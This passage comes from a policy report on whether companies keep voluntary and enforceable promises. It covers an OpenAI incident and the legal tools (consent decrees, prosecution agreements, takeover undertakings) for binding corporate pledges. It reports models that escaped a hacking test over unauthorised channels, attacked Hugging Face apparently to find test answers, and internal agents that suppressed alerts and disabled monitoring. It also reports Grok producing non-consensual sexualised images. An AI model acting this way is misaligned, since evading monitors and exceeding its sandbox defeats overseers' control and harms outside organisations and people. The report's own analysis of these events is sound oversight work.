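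It is hard to judge Character.AI's sincerity from the timing of its ban. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companions altogether. Still, the ban was expensive for a company popular with teenagers, and a firm that only wanted good headlines could have offered more filters instead.

xAI's promise was too narrow in the same way as the FBI's. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The promise covered Grok's account on X, but people could also use the chatbot privately. Reuters, in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), described how nine reporters gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented.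 It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The public account was no longer producing such images in anything like the same numbers.

xAI therefore seems to have largely done what it said while continuing much of what people had complained about. Ofcom had called the new restrictions welcome but kept its investigation open, much as a court applying the voluntary cessation test would have done.

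### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had already promised to contain dangerous models well before any of them escaped. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, has required safeguards for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even during development. But the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the policy.

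The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, they communicated through unauthorised channels and got onto the internet. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face concluded the models had been looking for the test answers.

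OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and pledged to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days later, under pressure from executives elsewhere in the industry, it said it would publish a technical report, but Fortune (2026) noted that the company gave no timeline. More promises followed over the next four months.

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Room for manoeuvre | Record by early December |
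|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Publish a technical report on the attack | No deadline at first | Published on 26 August |
| 18 August | Isolate risky work from the internet and monitor more of it | OpenAI had only "started implementing" the stronger rules | A research model gained limited internet access in September |
| 16 September | Disclose simple incidents within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 | OpenAI sorts the cases, and complex ones have no fixed limit | California alleges that OpenAI withheld many incidents |
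| 28 September | Write a framework for safety documentation in frontier training | OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" | OpenAI described new safety cases and reviews in November |
| 18 November | Train frontier models offline and stop their output within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI can change the rules itself | Too early to judge |

Publishing the report is the clearest example of a promise OpenAI kept. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the models' behaviour, and they published their findings the same day. This outside access matters more than the publication date because OpenAI could not fully control what the two organisations wrote. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), they found that OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the activity, the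 earliest in late May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that some details remained undisclosed.

OpenAI also paused some of its work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

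OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. That is hard to reconcile with its own post, where OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments behind the changes and said it stopped some research immediately afterwards. But the other development was that Astra might be rated critical, and Forlini notes that OpenAI had already committed in the framework to pausing at that level. Keeping a promise made 16 months earlier, even though doing so delays research, is better evidence of reliability than making a new one.

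OpenAI's pause is not proof of sincerity, because California's SB 53 had by then given the company a legal reason to follow its published framework. Pausing also made commercial sense, since OpenAI had just lost control of its models and could not risk losing it again.

The August promises had a mixed start. OpenAI said that it had added controls to keep risky work off the internet, and that if staff could not dismiss a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were "expected to pause the activity". About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access anyway, because the isolation had failed or was not yet complete. But OpenAI did then stop training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

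The same November post describes the offline training and the 35-second limit. That limit starts when someone gives the order to stop. In the summer, the longest delay was in noticing that anything was wrong, which a faster switch would not have shortened. OpenAI says that training now stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, but that depends on the monitors working. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Evidence that the monitors work therefore matters more than the number of seconds.

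OpenAI published the post two days after California sued. The suit may explain the timing, but the company could hardly have built the system in two days, and it had already been under legal pressure for months. In August, 15 states jointly demanded more transparency about the attack (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026), and in late September California served the company with a subpoena. The post mostly describes what OpenAI already does, and a false description would be very risky for a company that the state had just accused of misdescribing its safeguards. The post is therefore fairly good evidence that the system existed in November 2026, but much weaker evidence that it will still exist in two years.

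The disclosure promise is harder to assess. When OpenAI made it, the company also revealed six incidents, the earliest almost a year old. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it. But complex cases, often those involving other companies, go on a slower track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably have gone on the slower track, so the firm deadlines may not apply to the incidents outsiders most want to know about.

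### What California alleges

In its suit of 16 November, the California Attorney General's Office mainly accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. By early December no court had ruled on any of these claims.

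OpenAI accepts that its models escaped and accessed other organisations' systems. It also acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. This admission probably helps the state most, but the outcome will still depend on exactly what OpenAI said, when it said it, and how an ordinary reader would have understood it. "We monitor our models" could mislead people if much of the work went unmonitored, whereas "we monitor our highest-risk training" might have been accurate.

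According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. Some of the others could still be under investigation, or OpenAI may have considered them too minor to publish. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and has not released the full list.

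OpenAI objects that other major labs face the same problem, but it also defends its own response. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, citing its technical report, the independent reports and stronger safeguards. He said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. His statement is a better response to the claim that OpenAI has done too little since July than to the claim about what it told the public before then.

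OpenAI's new promises would not pass the voluntary cessation test. They cover containment, but much of the complaint is about misleading statements and withheld information. OpenAI can withdraw them without anyone's consent. It still develops models with dangerous capabilities, so it could easily return to riskier testing, and it has not yet had a chance to show how it behaves after the pressure ends. The suit would continue even if the promises were perfect, because California also wants penalties and any profits from past violations.

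The promises could help OpenAI in court. California wants an order that would force the company to change its practices, and OpenAI can argue, as the defendants did in *W. T. Grant*, that it has already changed them and no order is needed. Observers should be wary of that argument, because if OpenAI intends to keep training its models offline anyway, a carefully written order to do so would burden it little and would prevent it from dropping the rule by editing a web page.

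## Consent decrees, settlements and takeover undertakings

Regulators, prosecutors and merger authorities have several ways to make a company's promise binding besides the kind of court order that California wants against OpenAI. These methods differ mainly in who decides whether the company has broken its promise.

| Instrument | Who approves it | Who decides whether there was a breach | What can follow a breach |
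|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A judge | The judge | Contempt, with fines or stricter terms |
| Agency order | The agency | A court, once the agency has a case brought | Civil penalties |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, with little say for the judge | Prosecutors | Trial on the original charge |
| Undertaking to a merger authority | The authority | The authority, subject to appeal | Fines, or loss of the approval |
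| Undertaking to Britain's Takeover Panel | The bidder, after consulting the Panel | The Panel | Public criticism, or a court order to comply |

### How each one binds

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. It usually goes through these steps:

1. The two sides negotiate. The defendant normally admits nothing, and it can agree to more than the plaintiff could have won at trial.
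2. A judge decides whether the terms are lawful, fair and in the public interest. The judge can question the lawyers and refuse to sign, but generally can't rewrite the deal. A federal judge in California approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states after one such hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.
3. In many cases an independent monitor, whom the defendant pays, reports to the court on progress.
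4. If the defendant disobeys, the plaintiff can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. The plaintiff has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, and the order has to be clear enough that the defendant knew what it required.
5. Either side can ask the judge to modify the decree.
6. The decree ends on a fixed date, or when the defendant persuades the judge that it has complied for long enough and that the original problem is gone.

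The main way out of a consent decree is to ask the court to modify it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with one prisoner per cell, then asked to put two in some cells because the number of prisoners had grown. An older test let a defendant out only if it faced a "grievous wrong". The Court adopted an easier test for decrees that reform public institutions. The defendant must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and the new terms should solve the problem that change created without reducing the decree to the legal minimum. Ordinarily, the defendant can't rely on a change it actually expected when it signed. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found that lower courts later disagreed about whether the easier test also applied to companies. Even under that test, an AI developer would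 struggle to escape a decree by arguing that its rivals had become faster, because it could hardly claim that it hadn't expected them to.

A company facing a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can consent to an order, often lasting 20 years, that the agency issues without first going to a judge. The order matters because, as the FTC explained in 2019, breaking it can bring substantial civil penalties that the agency can't seek in a first case. The agency can also reopen the order, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it. This makes the order less rigid than a contract, since the agency can tighten it and the company can ask the agency to drop it.

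In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but agree not to pursue it for a few years. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty, and promises to reform. If prosecutors are satisfied at the end, they ask the court to dismiss the charge. Otherwise, they can take the company to trial and use its admissions against it. That threat is severe, but nobody can force prosecutors to go to trial when a company breaks its promises.

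Merger authorities have the most power before a deal closes. A company that wants approval offers to sell a business or to behave in a certain way. The authority often asks customers and rivals whether that would be enough, and it makes its approval conditional on the promise. In the European Union, a company that breaks such a condition can lose the approval and be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. But once two companies have merged their staff and systems, separating them is slow and costly, so authorities sometimes won't let a merger go ahead until the company has found a buyer for the business it has to sell.

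### Facebook and Boeing

Two American cases are old enough to follow from the promise to the penalty.

| | Facebook | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Original promise | FTC order, 2012 | Deferred prosecution agreement, January 2021 |
| When the conduct at issue began | About December 2012 | During the agreement's three-year term |
| What came to light first | Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, March 2018 | A panel blew off a 737 Max in flight, January 2024 |
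| Government announced a breach | July 2019 | May 2024 |
| New payments | $5 billion | $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million for victims' families |

Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted the 2012 order to settle charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then shared it. The order barred the company from misrepresenting how it handled personal data and required a privacy programme and an independent auditor.

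The main problem was that apps could collect data about a user's friends, who had never installed the apps. According to the FTC (2019), the government alleged in its later complaint that Facebook removed a warning about this from its central privacy page four months after the order became final, while the sharing went on. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but separately told developers with existing apps that they had another year. The FTC alleged that some apps still received friends' data until at least June 2018.

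The FTC brought no charge under Facebook's 2011 consent order before 2018, despite complaints from privacy groups, including EPIC, which keeps a chronology of the case (*Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*). It confirmed an investigation only after revelations that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million people. More than six and a half years passed between the first alleged breach and the settlement.

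Facebook's $5 billion fine is poor evidence that the 2012 order had been a strong deterrent, because the company had little reason to expect a fine that large. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and far more than any earlier privacy fine. In August 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for breaking its own FTC order, a record at the time, and Facebook's revenue that year was about $5 billion. Even if its managers had foreseen the exact fine, discounting it at 15 percent a year would have cut it to roughly $2 billion. Later companies had more reason for caution because they could see what Facebook had paid.

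The second order runs for 20 years and does much more to detect violations. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg has to certify compliance every quarter and is personally liable for a false statement. The outside assessor can't rely mainly on what managers say, which suggests the FTC thought the earlier auditors had. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

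The assessor's review, which covered the six months to April 2021, found gaps in the new programme. The FTC acted on them about two years later, in May 2023, when it alleged further breaches and proposed stricter terms, including limits on the use of minors' data and a halt to new features until the assessor confirmed that the programme worked. Facebook, by then called Meta, disputes the findings. Some of the other alleged breaches dated from before the second order took effect in April 2020, so the FTC took at least three years to act on them.

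But the new terms were still not in force in 2026, because the parties disagreed about the legal status of the privacy terms they had already signed. In its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the FTC treated those terms as an agency order that it could modify. Meta argued that they were part of the court's order approving the settlement. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, Judge Randolph (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with Meta that they were part of the court's order. He wrote that a consent decree is "essentially a contract" and that this one included the attached terms. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could change them. In April 2026 the government was opposing a renewed attempt by Meta to stop the proceedings, according to Yuan and Swift (2026) in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop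 reopening of $5bn privacy settlement*. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta has also told the trial judge that only his court has jurisdiction. The drafters could have prevented years of litigation by specifying which body could amend the terms.

The federal settlement also did not protect Meta from other enforcers. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge then ordered it to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's figure, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The award punished false statements to the public, not a breach of the FTC's order. If it survives any appeal, it is still relevant to estimating what a broken assurance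 might cost.

Boeing's agreement followed two crashes of its 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The company admitted that employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft's flight-control software. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". According to PubKGroup, prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they concluded the misconduct was not pervasive. Boeing instead had to meet prosecutors every quarter and report on itself each year (Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*).

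Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in mid-air. Prosecutors had six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied, and on 14 May the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told the court that Boeing had not.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Prosecutors wrote that Boeing had taken "considerable steps" to improve its compliance programme but had not extended it far enough into manufacturing. In its own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy, but senior executives prioritised keeping aircraft moving through the factory. Compliance staff took no part in those assessments, so nobody considered whether the practice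 could lead to false statements to the regulator. Prosecutors were judging whether the programme was good enough, which is harder than judging whether it existed, and Boeing maintained that it had honoured the earlier agreement.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The deal included an independent monitor, three years of probation and at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety (Fortune (2024)). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it that December, partly because of how the parties planned to choose the monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department, now under a new administration, offered better terms. Boeing would not have to plead guilty, and a consultant of its own choosing would replace the monitor. The $455 million requirement remained, but Boeing could count money it had already spent since July 2024 towards it.

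O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he said the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. Fortune (2025) also reported his view that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. He had little leverage, because prosecutors had committed in the agreement not to pursue the case even if he refused to dismiss it. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

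The breach cost Boeing $688 million in a new penalty and compensation, and prosecutors can still revive the case if they find another violation during the two years of the new agreement. But the breach did not lead to a criminal trial, which was the threat behind the 2021 agreement. The Justice Department defended its choice by pointing out that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. Prosecutors will often have a reason like that, so observers should expect enforcement to be much less likely than the text of such an agreement suggests. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close* (2025) draws a similar lesson, that the outcome depends far more on prosecutors' discretion than on judges.

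### Kraft, SoftBank and a change in the rules

A fair test of whether enforceability makes companies keep their promises would compare similar companies that made similar promises, some enforceable and some not. Britain changed its takeover rules between two well-known deals, which makes a fairly close comparison possible.

Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, announced in 2007 that it would close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move production to Poland. When the American company Kraft began its bid for Cadbury in September 2009, it said it believed it could keep the factory open. Kraft took control in February 2010 and confirmed the closure within days, with the loss of around 400 jobs, as Just Food reported. By then the move was too far along to reverse cheaply.

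The Takeover Panel, which polices bids in Britain, publicly criticised Kraft in May 2010. It accepted that Kraft had held "an honest and genuine belief" (*Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*), but found that the company should not have published it without knowing the details of Cadbury's plans. The Panel had last issued such a criticism in 2007 (Corporate Law and Governance, 2010). It had no power to fine Kraft (ConfectioneryNews, *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid*, 2010). When a parliamentary committee asked the UK Government to monitor Kraft's other commitments, the Government agreed but said it had limited powers to enforce them.

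Kraft executive Marc Firestone defended the company by saying it had "never made a promise or a commitment", as quoted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury*. On the text alone, he had a point, because Kraft had stated a belief, which can suggest a promise without making one. But much of the public had heard a promise, and the BBC's *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge* described the closure as a broken one.

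Britain then changed the Takeover Code twice. From 2011, the Code generally held bidders to their statements for a year unless circumstances changed materially. The Panel divided such statements into two classes in January 2015, after the American drug company Pfizer made contested assurances about British research during its failed bid for AstraZeneca.

| | Post-offer undertaking | Post-offer intention statement |
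|---|---|---|
| What the bidder has to do | Carry it out by a stated date | Hold the intention honestly and on reasonable grounds |
| Wording | Specific enough for others to judge objectively | Accurate when the bidder makes it |
| If plans change | The bidder can use only exceptions it stated at the start, with the Panel's consent | The bidder has to consult the Panel and announce its reasons if this happens within a year |
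| Checking | Reports to the Panel, and a supervisor if the Panel wants one | Since 2018, a public statement after a year on what the bidder did |
| Enforcement | The Panel can ask a court to order compliance | No order to carry out the plan |

SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, was the first bidder to give undertakings under the new rules, when it bought the chip designer Arm for £24 billion in 2016. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its UK workforce within five years. Arm met the workforce target by the September 2021 deadline, and its headquarters stayed in Cambridge.

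Kraft's unenforceable statement failed and SoftBank's enforceable one held, which suggests that enforceability matters, but the two promises also differed in how much they required. Kraft would have had to reverse a closure in which Cadbury had already invested. SoftBank was buying a growing company that needed engineers. Doubling a workforce in five years takes growth of about 15 percent a year, and Arm's worldwide staff had been growing at least that fast before the deal. SoftBank's undertaking may therefore not have been very deep, in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties.

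The timing of Arm's later job cuts, however, suggests that the undertaking had required something Arm did not want. In March 2022, six months after the undertakings expired, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15 percent of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. But Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm had collapsed a month earlier, and Arm was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Either could explain the timing.

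The new rules might not have kept Somerdale open. Kraft could have called its belief an intention statement, and it would then have had to explain the closure but not cancel it. The reform changed how much an observer can learn from a bidder's choice. Before 2015, a sincere bidder had no standard way to prove it meant what it said. Now a bidder that offers only an intention statement has declined a firmer option, and observers have reason to ask why. SoftBank's decision to give undertakings in 2016 was therefore informative before anyone could know whether it would comply. Two deals are too few to show how much of the difference in outcome came from the law, the companies' plans or luck.

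### What Facebook told Brussels about WhatsApp

Facebook's 2014 purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp often appears on lists of broken merger promises. During the European Commission's review of the deal, Facebook said it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal that October. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which made such matching possible.

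In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the merger review. It found that matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The fine was not for breaking a promise. WhatsApp's founder had publicly assured users that nothing would change for them, but the Commission had not made that assurance a condition of its approval. The approval stood because the Commission had considered what would happen if Facebook matched the accounts and had still seen no harm to competition.

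At the time, the Commission could fine a company up to 1 percent of its turnover for each offence of misleading it, and up to 10 percent for breaking a condition. Facebook's fines for misleading it totalled less than half of one percent. As under deception law, a regulator can punish a company for saying "we can't do this" only if the statement was untrue when it was made. A regulator that is relying on the company not to do something later needs a written promise not to do it, imposed as a condition.

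### How often such promises hold

Famous cases are a bad guide to how often companies comply, because orders that work get little attention. A better starting point is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a whole group of similar cases. The available base rates come from three fields, and none measures exactly what an observer of AI developers wants to know.

The best evidence is on merger remedies. *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), a study by the agency's staff, covers all 89 merger orders from those years and examines 50 in depth, mostly through interviews with buyers, rivals and customers. It counts a remedy as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it. By that standard, more than 80 percent of the 50 succeeded. All divestitures of a complete, ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70 percent of divestitures of selected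 assets, such as a product line without the factory or sales staff behind it.

The study has much less evidence on promises about conduct, such as supplying a rival on fair terms. The orders that relied mainly on such promises concerned mergers between suppliers and customers, and all of them succeeded too, but there were too few to give a useful success rate. The economist John Kwoka reached a less favourable conclusion in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), finding that prices rose more on average after mergers with conduct remedies than after those with divestitures. His sample was also small, and economists at the FTC disputed his methods. Neither side is a neutral judge, since the agency was evaluating its own orders.

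Divestiture has an advantage that doesn't depend on either study. A company can't easily take back a factory it has sold, but it can decide to break a promise about conduct at any time in the years the promise applies. Most AI pledges are promises about conduct, though a few could work like a sale, for example if a developer gave an outside body the only key to something it had promised not to use alone.

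The figure usually cited on deferred prosecution comes from Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, who estimated in October 2021 that companies with an earlier settlement accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions. This is a share of recent resolutions, not of companies that had settled before, so it doesn't measure the chance that a company reoffends, though people sometimes read it that way. The advocacy group Public Citizen came closer to measuring that chance in 2019, when it counted 38 companies with more than one deferred or non-prosecution agreement, out of more than 500 agreements since 1992, or roughly 8 percent of the companies involved.

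Even 8 percent is hard to interpret. Companies that settled late in the period had less time to offend again. A bank with 200,000 employees may break the law again in a division that had nothing to do with the first offence. A second agreement can also be for the original offence, as Boeing's was. These figures measure how many companies prosecutors caught and settled with twice, which is only loosely related to how many kept the promises in their first agreement.

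All such rates count an undetected breach as compliance. A tally of FTC orders in 2017 would have counted Facebook's as a success, and Boeing's agreement would have looked sound until two days before it ended. A rough correction is to divide the observed breach rate by the chance of detecting a breach. If observers record 15 breaches among 100 orders and think half of all breaches are detected, the better estimate is 30. The correction is largest for promises about internal processes, where breaches are least likely to be detected.

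Selection bias, by contrast, can make decrees look less effective than they are. Authorities impose them on companies that have already done something seriously wrong, so these companies are probably more likely than others to offend again. A high rate of repeat offences among them doesn't mean that decrees fail, since the same companies might have done worse without one. That rate would also be a poor forecast for a developer with a clean record that signs similar terms. Monitored companies are also more likely to get caught, which makes supervision look less effective than it is.

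Decrees also look better than they are because governments tend to intervene after an unusually bad year, which is often followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does. Researchers who compare a company just before and just after a decree would credit the decree with that recovery. They can partly avoid this error by comparing organisations under a decree with similar ones without one, or by following them for many years.

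### When supervision ends

American police departments provide the longest record, since the Justice Department has been suing them over patterns of misconduct since the 1990s and many have finished their supervision. Pittsburgh signed the first of these consent decrees in 1997, and the court released most of its police bureau in 2002. Researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice returned after the release and found that the bureau had kept most of the reforms, such as a computer system that flagged officers with many complaints. Joshua Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, followed several departments for longer and found mixed results, with some losing part of what they had gained.

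Court supervision seems to make a difference. In *Going Local*, Li Sian Goh (2020) found that federal intervention was associated with fewer police killings where a court oversaw the reforms, but not clearly where it didn't. This is consistent with courts constraining police departments, and is a reason to expect some slippage once supervision ends. But unlike companies, police departments have no competitors and can't move to another state, and a new mayor or police chief can quickly change their priorities.

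Reforms last longer if they become expensive to undo. Pittsburgh had paid for its computer system and trained its supervisors to use it, so keeping it was easier than scrapping it. But a company will be tempted to drop a rule that costs money every month, like a delay before each product release, as soon as it can. To forecast what happens after a decree ends, an observer could therefore ask of each term whether the company would still choose it if it were free.

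Court supervision can also end early or never begin. In May 2025 the Justice Department asked judges to dismiss police consent decrees it had negotiated with Louisville and Minneapolis only months before, under the previous administration. The judges had not yet approved the decrees, so no court could enforce the cities' promises. The date a judge enters a consent decree therefore matters more than the date the parties sign it.

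In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for breaking an earlier FTC order and accepted a new one that requires regular privacy reports. On 15 May 2026 the company, now called X Corp., asked the FTC to modify the new order or set it aside, according to *EFF and Allies* (Budington, 2026), in which Budington opposes the request. X Corp. argues that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists", according to *Musk To FTC* (MediaPost, 2026). Elon Musk did replace the management and most of the staff after he bought the company, but it kept the user data that the order protects. If X Corp.'s argument succeeded, an AI developer under a 20-year order could make it too, since few AI developers will have the same owners, executives or products for even ten years. The Boeing agreement addresses part of this problem by requiring any buyer of a major part of the business to accept the same obligations,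 and a settlement with an AI developer would need at least that requirement.

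## Promises made to head off regulation

Companies also make promises so that legislators won't pass a law, as American video game companies did with their age ratings in 1994. Usually no judge or agency enforces such a promise. Apart from its reputation, the company's main reason to keep it is that legislators might otherwise take up the law again, and that threat can disappear within a year.

### How much a threat can extract

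The standard model comes from environmental economics. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), a regulator and a polluting firm can agree on how much pollution the firm will cut. If they don't, the legislature may pass a law that forces the firm to cut it. The firm accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the law would on average, and the regulator accepts any that does at least as much good as the law would on average. Some deal always suits both sides because an agreement lets the firm choose cheaper methods. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier working paper by the same economists, also found this.

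The size of the promise depends on the threat, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bill would make a developer test its next model for ten weeks. Testing would cost the developer $12 million a week under the law, but $10 million a week if it could use its own methods. Each of the first ten weeks of testing is worth $20 million to the public, and any further testing is worth nothing. Legislators subtract the developer's costs from the public's benefit, so they value the law at 10 × (20 − 12) = $80 million and each voluntary week at 20 − 10 = $10 million.

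If the bill has probability p of passing, legislators will accept 8p or more voluntary weeks, and the developer will agree to 12p or fewer.

| Chance that the bill passes | Fewest weeks legislators would accept | Most weeks the developer would agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 10 |

A developer that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will promise the smaller number, just enough to make the bill not worth pursuing. Regulators with more bargaining power can get closer to the larger one. Segerson and Miceli found that the ideal amount is possible, though not guaranteed, if legislation is likely enough. In this example, the developer would agree to all ten weeks only if the bill's chance of passing were above about 83 percent.

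A developer that promises four weeks of testing when the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing and one that promises two weeks when the chance is 25 percent have each offered the least they could, so the longer promise does not show more concern for safety. At 50 percent, the bill would have produced five weeks of testing on average, so legislators who accept four have traded a week of testing for lower costs and what they hope is certainty.

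### When the threat has to last

That certainty depends on the developer keeping its word. Matthieu Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007) considers agreements that courts cannot enforce and that a firm keeps only while it fears legislators will otherwise impose something worse.

Suppose the developer promised four weeks of testing, at a cost of $40 million, and must now decide whether to start. If it skips the tests, legislators could still pass the law in time to cover the same model, and the law would cost the developer $120 million. Leaving reputation aside, the developer will keep its promise only if the chance of that is at least 40/120, or one in three. If it had promised six weeks, the chance would need to be at least one in two. A 50 percent chance is therefore just enough to secure a six-week promise, but the developer will break that promise if the chance falls at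 all. Regulators who push for the largest promise may end up with less testing than those who settle for four weeks.

Glachant found that a law works better than an agreement if legislators can credibly threaten to pass it, and that agreements are most useful when lobbying would block the law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) similarly describes some voluntary programmes as weak tools that governments use because political opposition has ruled out a tax. A government that accepts a modest promise may therefore have had little to threaten the industry with.

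Most bills threaten a whole industry, which gives each firm a reason to let the others make the promises. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can prevent an agreement. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part when the government threatens a tax unless the industry meets a joint target. The firms that sign may simply be the ones whose refusal would have brought on the tax, so they are not necessarily more sincere than the rest.

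### Self-policing under the Clean Air Act

The closest test of these ideas is Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to improve their compliance if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record.

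Surveillance helped and threats hurt, even though companies fear inspectors largely because of the sanctions that may follow. Surveillance continues after a facility commits, so it raises the chance of detection when managers are deciding whether to do the work. Surveillance of competitors helps too, because a facility that spends money on compliance is less likely to lose business to one that doesn't. A threat that ends when a facility signs has no such lasting effect, and it also leads facilities with no intention of changing to sign. The more reliable utilities in Delmas and Montes-Sancho's study also depended more on their regulators.

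Short and Toffel instead emphasise that some managers comply because they think they should, and that regulators' choice of enforcement tools can strengthen or undermine that motive. If the only effect of a threat is to attract insincere facilities, it may still do some good. Suppose 30 of 100 facilities would commit without a threat, and 24 of those would follow through. With a threat, 80 commit and 34 follow through. The follow-through rate falls from 80 percent to about 43 percent, but ten more facilities improve. If the threat also makes some of the original 24 resentful enough to stop trying, however, the total could fall. A lower follow-through rate among facilities that committed is consistent with either outcome, so the study is better evidence on how far to trust a promise made under threat than on whether regulators should make threats.

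The result for companies with poor records is discouraging, because these are the companies regulators most want to reform. Some may be unwilling to comply, and others may lack the staff or systems to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

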